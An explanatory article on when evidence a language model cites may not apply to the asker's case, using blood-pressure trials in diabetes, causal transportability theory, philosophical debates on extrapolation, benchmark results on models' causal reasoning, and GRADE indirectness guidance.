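# Getting language models to flag when cited evidence may not apply to the case at hand

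## What it means for cited evidence to apply

Large language models often cite sources when they answer factual questions. Cited evidence applies to a case when its result holds for the person, place or question at hand. Applicability is separate from accuracy. A model can cite a real study, report its numbers correctly and still mislead the person asking. The study may have covered a different kind of patient, other researchers may have got a different result, or the model may have picked its studies from a larger set that supports the opposite conclusion.

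A model flags a problem with cited evidence when it names a misfit or conflict in the evidence and explains what follows from it. Most of the research on the subject comes from medicine, where a doctor reading a trial report has to ask whether the patients in it resemble the patient being treated.

### How a model produces a cited answer

Most cited answers come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system, often the model itself, turns the question into search queries, and a search engine returns a ranked list of passages. The top few go into the model's input with the question, and the model reads them and writes an answer. A system can add citations in a separate last step, but in many systems the model writes citation markers along with the answer, as if they were ordinary words. *VeriCite* (2025), a paper on making citations more reliable, calls this "intrinsic attribution".

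The candidate pool, meaning all the documents the system could have read for the question, is nearly always much larger than the list of citations, which is the only part the reader sees. This is because the search leaves out documents it ranks low, and the model then doesn't use everything it reads.

The usual check on a finished answer is for citation support, meaning that the cited passage backs the sentence that cites it. *VeriCite* automates this check with a natural language inference model, which classifies whether one text implies another. Even this narrow check can be hard for readers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) observed in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that systems usually attach citations to whole sentences or paragraphs, and that a cited sentence may omit something a reader needs to verify the claim, so the reader has to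 read the surrounding text.

A bigger gap is that the check only compares a sentence with a passage and uses no information about the person who asked. A sentence can therefore pass perfectly even when the evidence is about people unlike them.

### Trials, validity and risk

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to treatments by chance. The groups then differ at the start only by luck, so a later difference in their health is good evidence of what the treatment did. These trials tend to have high internal validity, the extent to which a study supports a claim of cause and effect about the people who took part. External validity is the extent to which the result holds outside the study. Random assignment does not improve it, because it depends on who enrolled, how their doctors treated them and how they compare with people outside the study. Statisticians have worked out formal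 conditions for carrying a result from one population to another, and people who grade medical evidence lower their confidence when the studies are a poor match for the question.

External validity is a property of a whole study, whereas applicability concerns a single case. A trial result that holds for nearly all adults with high blood pressure may still not hold for a patient with a rare kidney disease.

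A single trial also needs to be read alongside others. In a systematic review, researchers set their search rules in advance, collect every study that meets them, and often pool the results into one estimate through meta-analysis.

To compare a study with a question, reviewers break both into population, intervention, comparator and outcome (PICO). A study can match a question on some of these parts and not on others. *Evaluation of Intensive vs Standard Blood Pressure Reduction*, a systematic review about dementia, has a table that breaks down one of the trials described below in this way. It lists the trial's population, its two blood-pressure targets and its outcomes, which include heart attacks, strokes, and tests of memory and processing speed. The trial can therefore fit a question about the heart well without fitting a question about cognition in the same way.

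A relative risk is the ratio between the rates of events in two groups, while an absolute risk is the share of people who have an event. Pills that halve a patient's risk make the same relative change whether that risk starts at 2 in 10 or 2 in 1,000, but the patient has much more to gain from taking them in the first case.

### One question and three trials

Suppose a person with type 2 diabetes asks a chatbot whether to aim for a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) below 120 millimetres of mercury. Three large randomised trials have compared this target with one of below 140.

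The best-known trial is SPRINT, the Systolic Blood Pressure Intervention Trial, published in 2015. It enrolled American adults aged 50 or older with a raised risk of cardiovascular disease and excluded anyone with diabetes. The investigators stopped it early because the group with the lower blood-pressure target was doing so much better. In *Effects of Intensive Blood-Pressure Control in Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, Cushman, Evans and colleagues (2010) had reported no significant benefit on the main outcome in the blood-pressure part of ACCORD, a trial in which everyone had type 2 diabetes. In *Intensive Blood-Pressure Control in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, Bi, Li and colleagues (2024) did report a benefit in BPROAD, a Chinese trial that also enrolled only people with type 2 diabetes.

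| | ACCORD BP (2010) | SPRINT (2015) | BPROAD (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4,733 in the US and Canada, all with type 2 diabetes | 9,361 in the US, none with diabetes | 12,821 in China, all with type 2 diabetes |
| Mean age | 62 | 68 | 64 |
| Follow-up | 4.7 years (mean) | 3.3 years (median) | 4.2 years (median) |
| Main-outcome events per 100 people a year, target below 140 | 2.09 | 2.19 | 2.09 |
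| The same, target below 120 | 1.87 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Hazard ratio, main outcome (95% interval) | 0.88 (0.73 to 1.06) | 0.75 (0.64 to 0.89) | 0.79 (0.69 to 0.90) |
| Hazard ratio, death from any cause | 1.07 (0.85 to 1.35) | 0.73 (0.60 to 0.90) | 0.95 (0.77 to 1.17) |
| Main outcome includes heart failure | No | Yes | Yes |

A hazard ratio is a relative measure. SPRINT's 0.75 means that the group with the lower target had events at three quarters of the other group's rate. The absolute difference was about half a percentage point a year, and the investigators calculated that 61 people had to aim for the lower target for a little over three years to prevent one event. The interval in brackets gives the range of true effects that the data are reasonably compatible with. ACCORD's interval includes 1, which would mean no difference between the groups, so its result counts as not significant.

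"Not significant" is easy to misread as "no effect". Events in ACCORD's standard group came at about half the rate the planners had assumed, which left the trial with less power to detect a difference, and Cushman and colleagues noted that their data did not exclude a 27% benefit. The two diabetes trials disagree less than their headline results suggest, since each trial's estimate (0.88 in ACCORD, 0.79 in BPROAD) lies inside the other's confidence interval. ACCORD also assigned its participants at random to strict or standard control of blood sugar, and Bi and colleagues suspect that this obscured the benefit of the lower blood pressure target, which seemed to be confined to people on standard sugar control. *Efficacy and safety of intensive vs. standard blood pressure control*, a later review that pooled the trials in people with type 2 diabetes, found a relative risk of 0.82 for major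 cardiovascular events and no difference in deaths.

BPROAD fits the question better than SPRINT, but imperfectly for anyone outside China. In BPROAD, about 72% of the people who had a main-outcome event had a stroke, compared with about 22% in ACCORD. Bi and colleagues list other ethnic populations among the groups to whom their findings may not extend.

### Misfit, conflict and selection

With these trials to draw on, a model can go wrong in several ways without writing a false sentence.

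It might answer that aiming below 120 is worthwhile because in SPRINT it cut major cardiovascular events by 25%, with a link to the trial report. That claim is true and the report supports it, but the answer omits that SPRINT excluded people with diabetes, like the person asking. This is misfit in the population part of PICO. The omission is easy to make because the results sentences in the report's abstract don't mention diabetes. The exclusion is in the methods sentences and the conclusion, so a system that extracts only the passage with the hazard ratio would miss it.

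Or the model might write that trials in people with diabetes have shown benefits from the lower target, citing BPROAD for fewer cardiovascular events and ACCORD for fewer strokes. Both citations are accurate, and strokes did fall in ACCORD (hazard ratio 0.59). But describing both results as "benefits" hides a conflict between the trials. The reader does not learn that ACCORD showed no significant reduction in its main outcome, or that serious adverse events attributed to the drugs were more common with the lower target (3.3% of participants against 1.3%).

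Selective citation is harder to spot. Suppose the model cites SPRINT and BPROAD, correctly says which patients each one enrolled, and never mentions ACCORD. The reader sees two large trials in agreement and has no reason to suspect a third exists. A model that cited only ACCORD would mislead in the opposite direction. Bi and colleagues also discuss a fourth trial, ESPRIT, whose 4,359 participants with diabetes had a hazard ratio of 0.91, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.08.

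Detecting each failure requires a comparison that a citation-support check does not make. Detecting misfit requires comparing the study with the question, detecting conflict requires comparing the studies with each other, and detecting selection requires comparing the citations with the candidate pool. An answer may need all three comparisons because failures can occur together. A model that cites SPRINT alone, for example, has committed both misfit and selection.

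### A flag can be right and later out of date

In 2016, SPRINT was new, ACCORD was the large trial of the same blood pressure target in people with diabetes, and BPROAD would not enrol its first patient until 2019. A careful answer at the time would have flagged that SPRINT excluded people with diabetes and that the benefit for them was unproven. In 2024, BPROAD produced a hazard ratio for people with diabetes that was close to SPRINT's.

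Even so, it was right in 2016 to flag that the evidence left the question open, and the people closest to that evidence agreed. SPRINT's investigators listed people with diabetes among the groups to whom their result might not generalise. They thought a real difference between people with and without diabetes was unlikely, but could not rule it out. In a longer follow-up of ACCORD, presented in 2015, the overall reduction in events was a non-significant 9%, though participants on standard sugar control did seem to benefit (*Blood pressure control in type 2 diabetic patients*). Two years after SPRINT, the American Diabetes Association's new standards still set a target of below 140/90 for most patients with hypertension (ACP, *ADA's updated standards of diabetes care include recommendations for hypertension*, 2018). BPROAD's investigators ran their trial because the best target in diabetes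 was uncertain, as they explained in *Rationale and design for the Blood Pressure Control Target in Diabetes (BPROAD)*.

The statement "SPRINT did not test this in people with diabetes" was correct in 2016 and is still correct. "The lower target will not help you" would have been an error even in 2016, because nobody had shown that. Graders should therefore judge a model's flags by what the evidence supported on the day of the answer, not by how later trials turned out.

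The same flag would do harm if a model repeated it unchanged today, because it would leave out the trial that later studied the group SPRINT excluded. The advice has also changed. *Hypertension 2026 ADA Guidelines* (2025) reproduces the association's 2026 standards, which set a goal of below 130/80 for patients who can reach it safely and encourage a systolic goal below 120 for people at high cardiovascular or kidney risk.

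### What a useful flag contains

A useful flag has three parts: the difference, why it might matter, and what the reader should do about it. For a North American with type 2 diabetes asking today, it might read like this:

> SPRINT excluded people with diabetes, so it doesn't settle your question. Two other large trials studied people with type 2 diabetes. The newer one, in China, showed about a fifth fewer major cardiovascular events with a target below 120, but the older one, in North America, showed no clear reduction overall. Reaching a lower target usually takes more drugs, which can raise your potassium or lower your blood pressure too much. Your doctor can help you decide whether your heart or kidney risk is high enough to justify the lower target, and it's best not to change your medicines before you've talked.

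The difference has to be specific enough to check. "The study population may differ from you" is too vague, because the reader cannot tell how it differs. The difference also has to matter to the decision, but it need not be a reason for caution. Diabetes raises cardiovascular risk two- to threefold at every level of systolic pressure, as Cushman and colleagues note, so a person with diabetes might have more to gain from a treatment that works. Nor does a difference refute the result. Guideline panels knowingly apply results despite differences like this one. *Intensive blood pressure control in type 2 diabetes*, a meta-analysis, traces the American and European advice to aim below 130 in type 2 diabetes mainly to benefits seen in people with hypertension in general.

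The part about what to do is the easiest for a model to skip. Without it, the reader knows that something is wrong but not whether to disregard the study, discount it or rely on it as before.

The stock disclaimer "individual results may vary, and this is not medical advice" is true, but it would be just as true in an answer to a 68-year-old American without diabetes who would have qualified for the SPRINT trial. One can test a caveat by moving it to an answer for someone the study fits well. If the caveat is still correct there, it gave no information about the first person's case.

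Even a specific caveat is over-flagging if the difference it describes does not matter to the decision. Bi and colleagues report that they collected some of their data by telephone during the Covid-19 lockdowns, in similar proportions in both groups. A model could pass that on accurately, with a citation, to the person deciding about a blood-pressure target, but it would only give them one more sentence to read before the one about diabetes.

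## Transportability: when a result can be carried to another population

A person with diabetes differs from the participants in SPRINT in having diabetes, and probably also in ways that have no bearing on the treatment, such as handedness. Deciding which differences matter requires some account of how a treatment produces its effect and in whom. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim give the most developed account in *External Validity* (2014), which builds on work they began publishing in 2011. They use the term transportability for the problem of whether and how researchers can calculate a causal effect in one population from an experiment in another. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) separates this from generalisability, which is the step from a sample to the wider population it came from. Applying the result of a trial in a sample of Londoners to London as a whole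 is a question of generalisability, while applying it to Lagos is a question of transportability.

Pearl and Bareinboim complained that earlier writers on external validity mostly listed "threats", meaning things that might go wrong when a result is applied to another population, and rarely stated the assumptions that would justify applying it. They thought this was because "threats are safer to cite than assumptions", since listing threats looks prudent and stating an assumption invites attack. A chatbot's stock caveat that "results may not generalise to you" is a threat in this sense.

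### Drawing what differs

A causal diagram represents variables as points and direct causal influences as arrows. In Pearl and Bareinboim's main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure the effect of a treatment X on an outcome Y in each age group Z. They want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. The diagram has an arrow from the treatment to the outcome, one from age to the outcome because age affects health, and one from age to the treatment because older people seek it more often.

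Randomisation removes that last arrow because treatment is now assigned by chance. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among people who happen to take treatment x, whereas P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if researchers gave x to everyone. The trial gives P(y | do(x)) for Los Angeles, but in New York researchers can only observe.

Pearl and Bareinboim then make a selection diagram by adding square nodes, labelled S, wherever the two populations may differ. An S node with an arrow to age means that the cities have different age distributions. If no S node points to the outcome, the diagram assumes that people of the same age respond to the treatment the same way in both cities. An analyst who can't defend that assumption has to add the node, but one who puts an S node on every variable has no reason left to think the trial is informative about New York.

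Reweighting the trial by age works if age blocks every path from the S nodes to the outcome, once the arrows into the treatment are gone. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables with this property S-admissible. In ordinary language, if two people are the same age and get the same treatment, knowing which city each lives in doesn't help to predict what happens to them. The characteristics must also be ones that the treatment does not change. When both conditions hold, this formula gives the effect in the new population:

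```
P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)
```

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| `P*` | A probability in the target population | New York |
| `P` | A probability in the study population | Los Angeles |
| `do(x)` | Researchers set the treatment to x | Everyone gets the treatment |
| `y` | The outcome | A heart attack, say |
| `z` | One value of the characteristic that differs | One age group |
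| `P(y \| do(x), z)` | Risk of the outcome under treatment in group z, from the trial | Risk among treated people in their sixties in Los Angeles |
| `P*(z)` | Share of the target population in group z | Share of New Yorkers in their sixties |
| `Σ_z` | Add up over all values of z | Add up over all age groups |

Researchers run the formula once for the treatment and once for the comparison, then subtract.

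### A worked example

Suppose a trial enrolled 80% younger people and 20% older people. The treatment lowered the risk of some bad event by 4 percentage points in the younger group and by 1 point in the older group. The trial's headline result is the average:

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 points.

Now take a target group that is 30% younger and 70% older. If each age group responds as it did in the trial, the effect is:

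0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 points.

About 29 people in the trial's population need the treatment to prevent one event, compared with about 53 in the target group.

Age is an effect modifier here, meaning the size of the treatment's effect depends on it. If the treatment had lowered risk by 3 points in both groups, the average reduction would have been 3 points for any mix of ages, and the age difference would not have mattered.

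Whether a characteristic modifies an effect can depend on whether one measures the effect in relative or absolute terms. A relative risk of 0.75 means a reduction of 2 percentage points for a person whose risk starts at 8%, but only half a percentage point for a person whose risk starts at 2%.

The same pattern may underlie the age example. Suppose the event is a sports injury, and the risk without treatment is 16% for younger people and 4% for older ones. Reductions of 4 points and 1 point then both correspond to a relative risk of 0.75, so age modifies the absolute effect but not the relative effect. A shortcut to the target group's average reduction is to take a quarter of its average risk without treatment, 7.6%, which gives 1.9 points. This is why doctors often carry over the relative risk and multiply it by the patient's own baseline risk. The shortcut gives the right answer only if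 the relative risk is constant, which can't be established from a trial's headline number.

### Where the calculation fails

Whether a result needs adjusting for a characteristic depends on why that characteristic differs between the populations. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the researchers recorded language skills instead of age, and that skills differ between the two cities. If the cities have the same mix of ages but New Yorkers learn the language earlier in life, the Los Angeles result carries over with no adjustment. If skills differ because New Yorkers are older, carrying it over unadjusted may be wrong. The data on treatment, outcome and language skills would fit either explanation. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal notion rather than a statistical one, since two analysts with identical data need different formulas if they have different causal diagrams.

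Variables that the treatment changes cause another problem. Suppose a drug prevents disease by lowering a blood marker, z. The results should then be weighted by the marker levels that people in the target population would have while taking the drug. Weighting by their levels before treatment can give the wrong answer. Some diagrams have no valid formula, and for more complicated diagrams, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) provides a procedure that decides whether one exists.

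The commonest worry is an effect modifier that nobody measured. Statisticians usually either reweight the trial's participants to resemble the target group or model the outcome and average it over that group. As *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, a common justification for both methods is the assumption that the measured characteristics fully account for the remaining differences between trial and target. No one can test that assumption with the trial's data and a description of the target group. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, worked out how wrong the answer is when it fails. If the hidden characteristic changes the effect in a linear way, then

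error = moderation strength × moderator imbalance.

Moderation strength is how much the characteristic changes the treatment's effect. Imbalance is how much the characteristic's distribution differs between the trial and the target group, among people who match on everything measured. Suppose a gene variant removes 3 points of benefit, and at every age, 10% of the trial's participants carry it but 40% of the target group do. The reweighted estimate of 1.9 points is too high by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so the true benefit is 1.0. The error would be zero if the variant were equally common in both groups or did not change the treatment's effect.

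Researchers don't know these two numbers for a variable they haven't measured, but they can ask how large the numbers would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Asiaee and colleagues suggest comparing the unmeasured variable with a measured one, for example by asking what would happen if the unmeasured variable mattered as much as age.

Adjusting for measured characteristics can leave much of the difference in results between populations unexplained. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) used 680 studies at 65 sites, from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social science experiments. It adjusted one site's result for characteristics such as age, gender, education and political ideology, and calculated a range that should have contained another site's result 95% of the time. The ranges contained it less often than that. Sometimes they did worse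 than ranges with no adjustment, because the adjustment made the remaining uncertainty look smaller than it was. The paper also cites work on welfare-to-work experiments in which differences in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites.

More encouragingly, Jin and colleagues found in the same data that the unexplained shift between two sites was usually no larger than the visible shift in participants' characteristics when they measured both on a standard scale. So the more a study's participants visibly differ from the target group, the more unseen difference one should allow for. They warn against extending this to cases where recruitment changes deliberately, such as from university students to middle-aged people. Medical trials often choose participants this way, and the experiments were in psychology, so the pattern may not hold for drugs.

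Transport also fails when the trial leaves out part of the target population. The formula needs a risk for every value of z that occurs in that population, and a trial that enrolled nobody over 85 can't supply one for that age group. If people over 85 make up a tenth of the target population, the gap may be tolerable, because an effect on them anywhere from 5 percentage points of benefit to 5 of harm would move the population's average by at most half a point either way. But a 90-year-old who asks a chatbot about the treatment needs the risk that the trial didn't measure. Similarly, SPRINT enrolled nobody with diabetes, so applying its result to people with diabetes requires assuming that they respond as other people do.

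### Why an average is not one person's effect

Even a perfectly transported result is an average. In the target group above, 1.9 points means 19 fewer events per 1,000 people. The treatment might have prevented events in 19 people and caused none, or prevented events in 50 and caused them in 31 others. A trial with one outcome per person can't distinguish these cases, because it observes each person either with the treatment or without it.

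Narrower groups reduce the problem but don't remove it. A 70-year-old woman with kidney disease is in the trial's older group, its female group and perhaps its kidney subgroup, and each may have a different average effect. The subgroup closest to her is usually also the smallest, so its estimate is the noisiest. A citation can give her at most the expected effect for people who resemble her in the characteristics researchers measured. That is often enough for a decision, so long as the answer doesn't present it as a forecast of what the treatment will do to her.

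### The dispute over how anyone could know

All of these calculations start from a diagram that someone has to justify. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their method requires the analyst to have enough background knowledge to judge where two populations may differ. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about where that knowledge could come from.

One difficulty, which the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle, seems to show that extrapolation is either unjustified or pointless. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, sets it out in a way that one can break into steps:

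1. Populations often differ in ways that affect how causes work, so nobody may simply assume that a cause found in population A works in population B.
2. To justify the inference, one has to show that the mechanism in B resembles the mechanism in A.
3. To show that, one has to study the mechanism in B.
4. But someone who knows the mechanism in B already knows whether the cause works there, and has no need of the study in A.

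Steel argues that researchers can carry a result to another population without knowing the whole mechanism. His example is aflatoxin B1, a mould toxin that causes cancer in several animal species. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which is itself a major cause of liver cancer. He says researchers only had to compare humans and animals at a late stage of the process, a bottleneck through which any effect of the toxin must pass. If the toxin's influence reaches that stage in humans, any earlier differences between the species did not stop it.

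Khosrowi replies that the toxin case is unusually favourable, since the researchers were explaining cancers that had already appeared in people already exposed. Someone deciding on a policy has to predict the effect of something that the target population has never tried. Khosrowi's example is a programme that hands out free bed nets against malaria, which works only if people hang the nets properly. In some places, people have used them for fishing. If a region has never had nets, there are no data on how its residents would use them. Handing some out to see would answer the question directly, but the trial from elsewhere would again be redundant.

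Khosrowi thinks reweighting has the same weakness, because it corrects for how common a characteristic is but assumes that the characteristic works the same way in both places. In one country, extra tuition might help pupils get more out of school, while in another it might carry a stigma that lowers their confidence. Adjusting for the number of pupils who get tuition would then push the estimate in the wrong direction. Khosrowi suggests using qualitative evidence. Residents can often say whether they would hang a mosquito net or fish with it, and researchers can test the insecticide on local mosquitoes. Such answers may be unreliable and won't reveal the size of the effect, but they can expose a difference that would stop the result from carrying over. A chatbot can similarly ask the user, for instance, whether they could manage a treatment's schedule.

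Nancy Cartwright, another philosopher of science, reaches a related conclusion from the idea of support factors, the other things that must be in place for a cause to have its effect. Most treatments depend on such factors, as the nets depended on people to hang them. A trial shows that a treatment worked for at least some participants under the trial's conditions. Whether it works elsewhere depends on whether its support factors are present there, and the trial's result does not list them. A good trial is therefore only part of the case for using a treatment elsewhere, and the rest has to come from local knowledge. Steel objects that this approach is only simple induction, and *How to Move across the Boundaries?* (陳, 2015) examines this objection by comparing the two accounts. *Against external validity* (Reiss, 2018) goes further and argues that framing the problem as one of external validity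 encourages poor reasoning about evidence.

Doctors need a quicker method. Much of evidence-based medicine, the movement to ground treatment in systematic research, relies on a rule that its critics call simple extrapolation: apply the trial's relative effect to the patient unless there is a compelling reason not to.

1. Relative effects are usually similar in different groups of patients. Within a meta-analysis, the relative risk typically doesn't vary significantly between trials.
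2. It is reasonable to assume what is usually true until something suggests otherwise.
3. So the burden of proof is on the person who thinks that this patient is an exception.

The philosopher Jonathan Fuller rejects the first premise as a myth, because nothing in mathematics or biology makes the relative risk a natural constant. A relative risk of 2 can't hold for people whose baseline risk is 60%, since it would give them a risk of 120%. The relative risks of dying and of surviving also can't both stay constant. If a treatment multiplies the risk of death by 0.75 at every baseline, it multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.022 for someone with an 8% risk and by about 1.005 for someone with a 2% risk. The evidence from meta-analyses is also weaker than it looks, since trials of one treatment often exclude the same kinds of patient, and a few trials can easily miss a real difference.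 Some relative risks are known not to carry over. For example, surgery to clear a narrowed neck artery prevents strokes in patients with severe narrowing, but the relative risk from trials in those patients does not apply to patients whose artery is 30 to 49% narrowed.

Fuller calls this inference a fallacy because it treats a lack of evidence against the transfer as evidence for it. One reviewer replied that Fuller was doing the same thing, because he knew of no justification for the rule and concluded that it had none. Fuller answered that he was objecting to the assumptions the rule depends on. A stronger reply is that a lack of evidence against the transfer is some evidence for it when people have looked. If several large trials enrolled both men and women and found similar effects, it is sensible to ignore the patient's sex. But if every trial excluded pregnant women, the lack of any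 known difference in pregnancy is very weak evidence that the results apply to them.

In *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) identify four often overlooked problems with reasoning from mechanisms, the obvious alternative to simple extrapolation. They don't recommend simple extrapolation either, because they think its past failures are enough to show that it isn't robust. It still seems defensible as a starting point, though how strongly depends on how varied the patients in the trials were. Evidence reviewers have their own working rules for judging this.

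### Which differences deserve a flag

The theory and the dispute imply that a model should flag a difference only if it plausibly changes the effect or the decision. Handedness doesn't need a flag when the evidence is about a blood-pressure drug, because nobody has a reason to think it alters what the drug does. A difference in how eagerly people seek a treatment doesn't need one either. Pearl and Bareinboim show that an S node pointing only to the treatment can be ignored, because randomisation removes its influence.

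The age difference in the worked example passes, because it cuts the benefit from 3.4 points to 1.9. Whether it changes the decision depends on the treatment's harms. If the treatment causes an equally serious side effect in 1 person in 100, it is worth taking with either benefit, though some people would refuse it for the smaller one and should be told about the difference. If the side effect occurs in 2.5 people in 100, the treatment does more good than harm in the trial's population but more harm than good in the target group. A difference can also change the decision without changing the benefit, as when a patient bleeds easily and the drug thins the blood.

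Fuller uses decision theory to make a related point. When a treatment is barely worth taking, even a small extra chance that the result doesn't apply can justify not taking it. The same doubt might therefore deserve a prominent flag when the decision is close, but no flag when the benefit is overwhelming.

The word "plausibly" makes the test hard to apply. If nobody has studied a difference, a defender of simple extrapolation would not mention it, while Fuller would want a warning. A model can often avoid taking sides by stating its assumption: "This applies to you if people with diabetes respond as others do, which this trial did not test." The reader then knows what the advice depends on, and a doctor can say whether the assumption is reasonable.

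### Whether language models can reason this way

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested parts of this reasoning by asking ten language models causal questions about simulated datasets. The researchers knew the right answers because they had written the equations behind the data. One of the six question categories covered external validity, including shifts between populations and transportability. The best model in that category, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 44.5% of the available points when it answered directly and 50.7% when it could write and run code. The next-best model scored 28.7% without code.

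These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the effect of hints is more informative. Across all categories, o4-mini scored 60.7% without code when the question gave the most guidance, such as naming the variable to adjust for, and 17.8% when it gave none. Much of the difficulty was in noticing that there was a problem, and a person asking a chatbot about a drug is unlikely to provide such a hint.

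A model also can't judge whether an effect will carry over without some idea of what the treatment does. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) used 7,207 registered trials to test whether models draw on knowledge of the treatment when they predict results. This ability increased with model size and was barely detectable in smaller models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. When the researchers replaced the real drug with an unrelated one, such as an allergy tablet in trials for heart and metabolic conditions, the predicted effects shrank. The models were therefore using the drug's identity to some extent, which is necessary for reasoning about transportability but far from sufficient.

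The most direct test comes from economics. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) uses 415 pairs of related findings from papers in leading economics and finance journals. A model received one study's finding and setting, then predicted whether the effect in a similar study in another setting was positive, negative, mixed or not significant. In one pair, the first study was a field experiment on insurance subsidies in the Chinese province of Jiangxi, and the second concerned a subsidised insurance exchange in the United States.

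Nineteen models averaged 74.75%, only 4.63 percentage points more than the 70.12% they would have scored by copying the first study's answer every time. The informative cases are the 124 pairs in which the two studies disagreed.

| Average accuracy of 19 models | Studies agree (291 pairs) | Studies disagree (124 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Second setting only | 83.3% | 55.8% |
| With an unrelated finding added | 79.4% | 51.8% |
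| With the related finding added | 87.7% | 44.3% |

When the studies disagreed, models did worse if they had seen the related study. An unrelated finding lowered their scores by about 4 points, so the extra text explains only part of the 11.5-point drop. Lee and colleagues conclude that models treat a real finding from a similar study as a precedent even where it doesn't hold. They had another model classify the explanations behind wrong answers from five of the models, and the most frequent error was applying the related study's result without qualification (26.1%).

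One weakness of the test is that 74 of the 124 disagreements involve a result that was mixed or not statistically significant. A small study can miss a real effect, so some of those pairs may not differ in their true effects. But the drop was larger, at 17.3 points, in the 50 pairs where one study found a positive effect and the other a negative one. Small samples are much less likely to explain those disagreements.

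Gemini 3.1 Pro got 80.6% of the disagreeing pairs right, Claude Opus 4.6 got 66.1%, and GPT-5.2 got 47.6%. Newer models have since replaced all three. The task is also hard for people. Three economists who each answered ten questions of this kind got 47.2% of the disagreeing pairs right, compared with 36.3% for the commercial models on the same questions, though the sample is too small to support a ranking. GPT-5 improved on the disagreeing pairs when its reasoning effort went from minimal to low, but showed no consistent gain beyond that. Tripling the length of the descriptions from 100 to 300 words raised accuracy over all pairs by less than a percentage point.

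## Indirectness: how evidence reviewers judge the fit between study and question

Panels that write medical guidelines constantly decide whether a difference between a study and the question they are answering matters, usually without a causal diagram or the data for reweighting. Many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for rating confidence in an estimated effect. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews, also uses it.

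Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome separately, so a treatment can have high-certainty evidence about strokes and low-certainty evidence about memory. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from observational studies, in which researchers did not assign the treatment, starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating, usually by one level at a time and to a minimum of "very low", for any of five problems: risk of bias (flaws in how the studies were run), imprecision (too little data), inconsistency (unexplained differences between results), publication bias (missing studies) and indirectness (a mismatch between the question studied and the reviewers' question). Evidence from a flawless trial can therefore be rated down because the trial addressed a slightly different question.

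### How reviewers decide whether a difference counts

*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) provides the current guidance on indirectness. Reviewers first define the target PICO, which is the PICO of the question they want to answer. They then compare it with the PICO of each study as conducted, which may differ from the plan. For example, a trial meant to include all patients may have enrolled only those at low risk. For each substantial difference, reviewers judge how likely it is to change the size of the effect substantially. The more likely this is, the stronger the case for rating down the evidence.

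Most differences don't pass this test. If a search for direct evidence turns up trials in people who are somewhat older, have a different ethnic background or have other illnesses, Guyatt and colleagues would typically leave the rating alone. Their reason is the premise behind simple extrapolation, that relative effects seldom differ between groups of patients, but they add a list of known exceptions. The likelihood of rating down depends heavily on which part of the PICO differs:

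| Part of PICO | Typical mismatch | Likelihood of rating down |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Trials in adults, question about children; other illnesses, such as diabetes | Low |
| Intervention | Different dose, patients who stopped taking the drug, outdated device | Intermediate |
| Comparator | Placebo or an inferior older drug | Substantial if an effective treatment already exists |
| Outcome | Bone density measured instead of fractures | High |

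Diabetes is one of the paper's examples in the low-likelihood row. A panel using this guidance in 2016 might therefore have applied SPRINT to people with diabetes without rating it down, and BPROAD's similar hazard ratio would later have supported that decision. But the panel would also have had a specific reason for doubt, because ACCORD had studied people with diabetes and its result was inconclusive. Rating down and flagging are separate decisions, so a panel can keep its rating and still tell readers that SPRINT excluded people with diabetes.

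Reviewers can call a difference indirectness only if the data don't let them test its effect. If the trials enrolled both younger and older people, reviewers can compare the results in the two groups, which comes under inconsistency (the subject of *Core GRADE 3*). If nearly all the participants were young and the question is about older people, reviewers have to reason from biology or from similar conditions. Guyatt and colleagues call this reasoning less secure.

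### Hard cases

Population differences rarely justify rating down, but they sometimes make a good trial almost useless. In 2020 and 2021, randomised trials showed that two antibody treatments reduced deaths from Covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Then the omicron variant spread, which had changes in the spike protein that the antibodies bind to. Nobody had run a trial against the new variant, but in the laboratory the antibodies neutralised it much less well. The guideline panel concluded that the old trials now provided only very indirect evidence, and strongly recommended against the treatments. A new patient could match the trlials' participants in age, sex and health and still be a poor fit, because the virus was different.

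A mismatch can also affect the evidence on benefits more than the evidence on harms. Trials in rare diseases are often too small to measure side effects, so reviewers borrow data from larger trials of the same drug in other illnesses. The benefits of steroids may differ between chronic hives and another inflammatory disease, but the side effects are likely to be similar. Guyatt and colleagues therefore suggest rating down the borrowed evidence on harms by one level or not at all.

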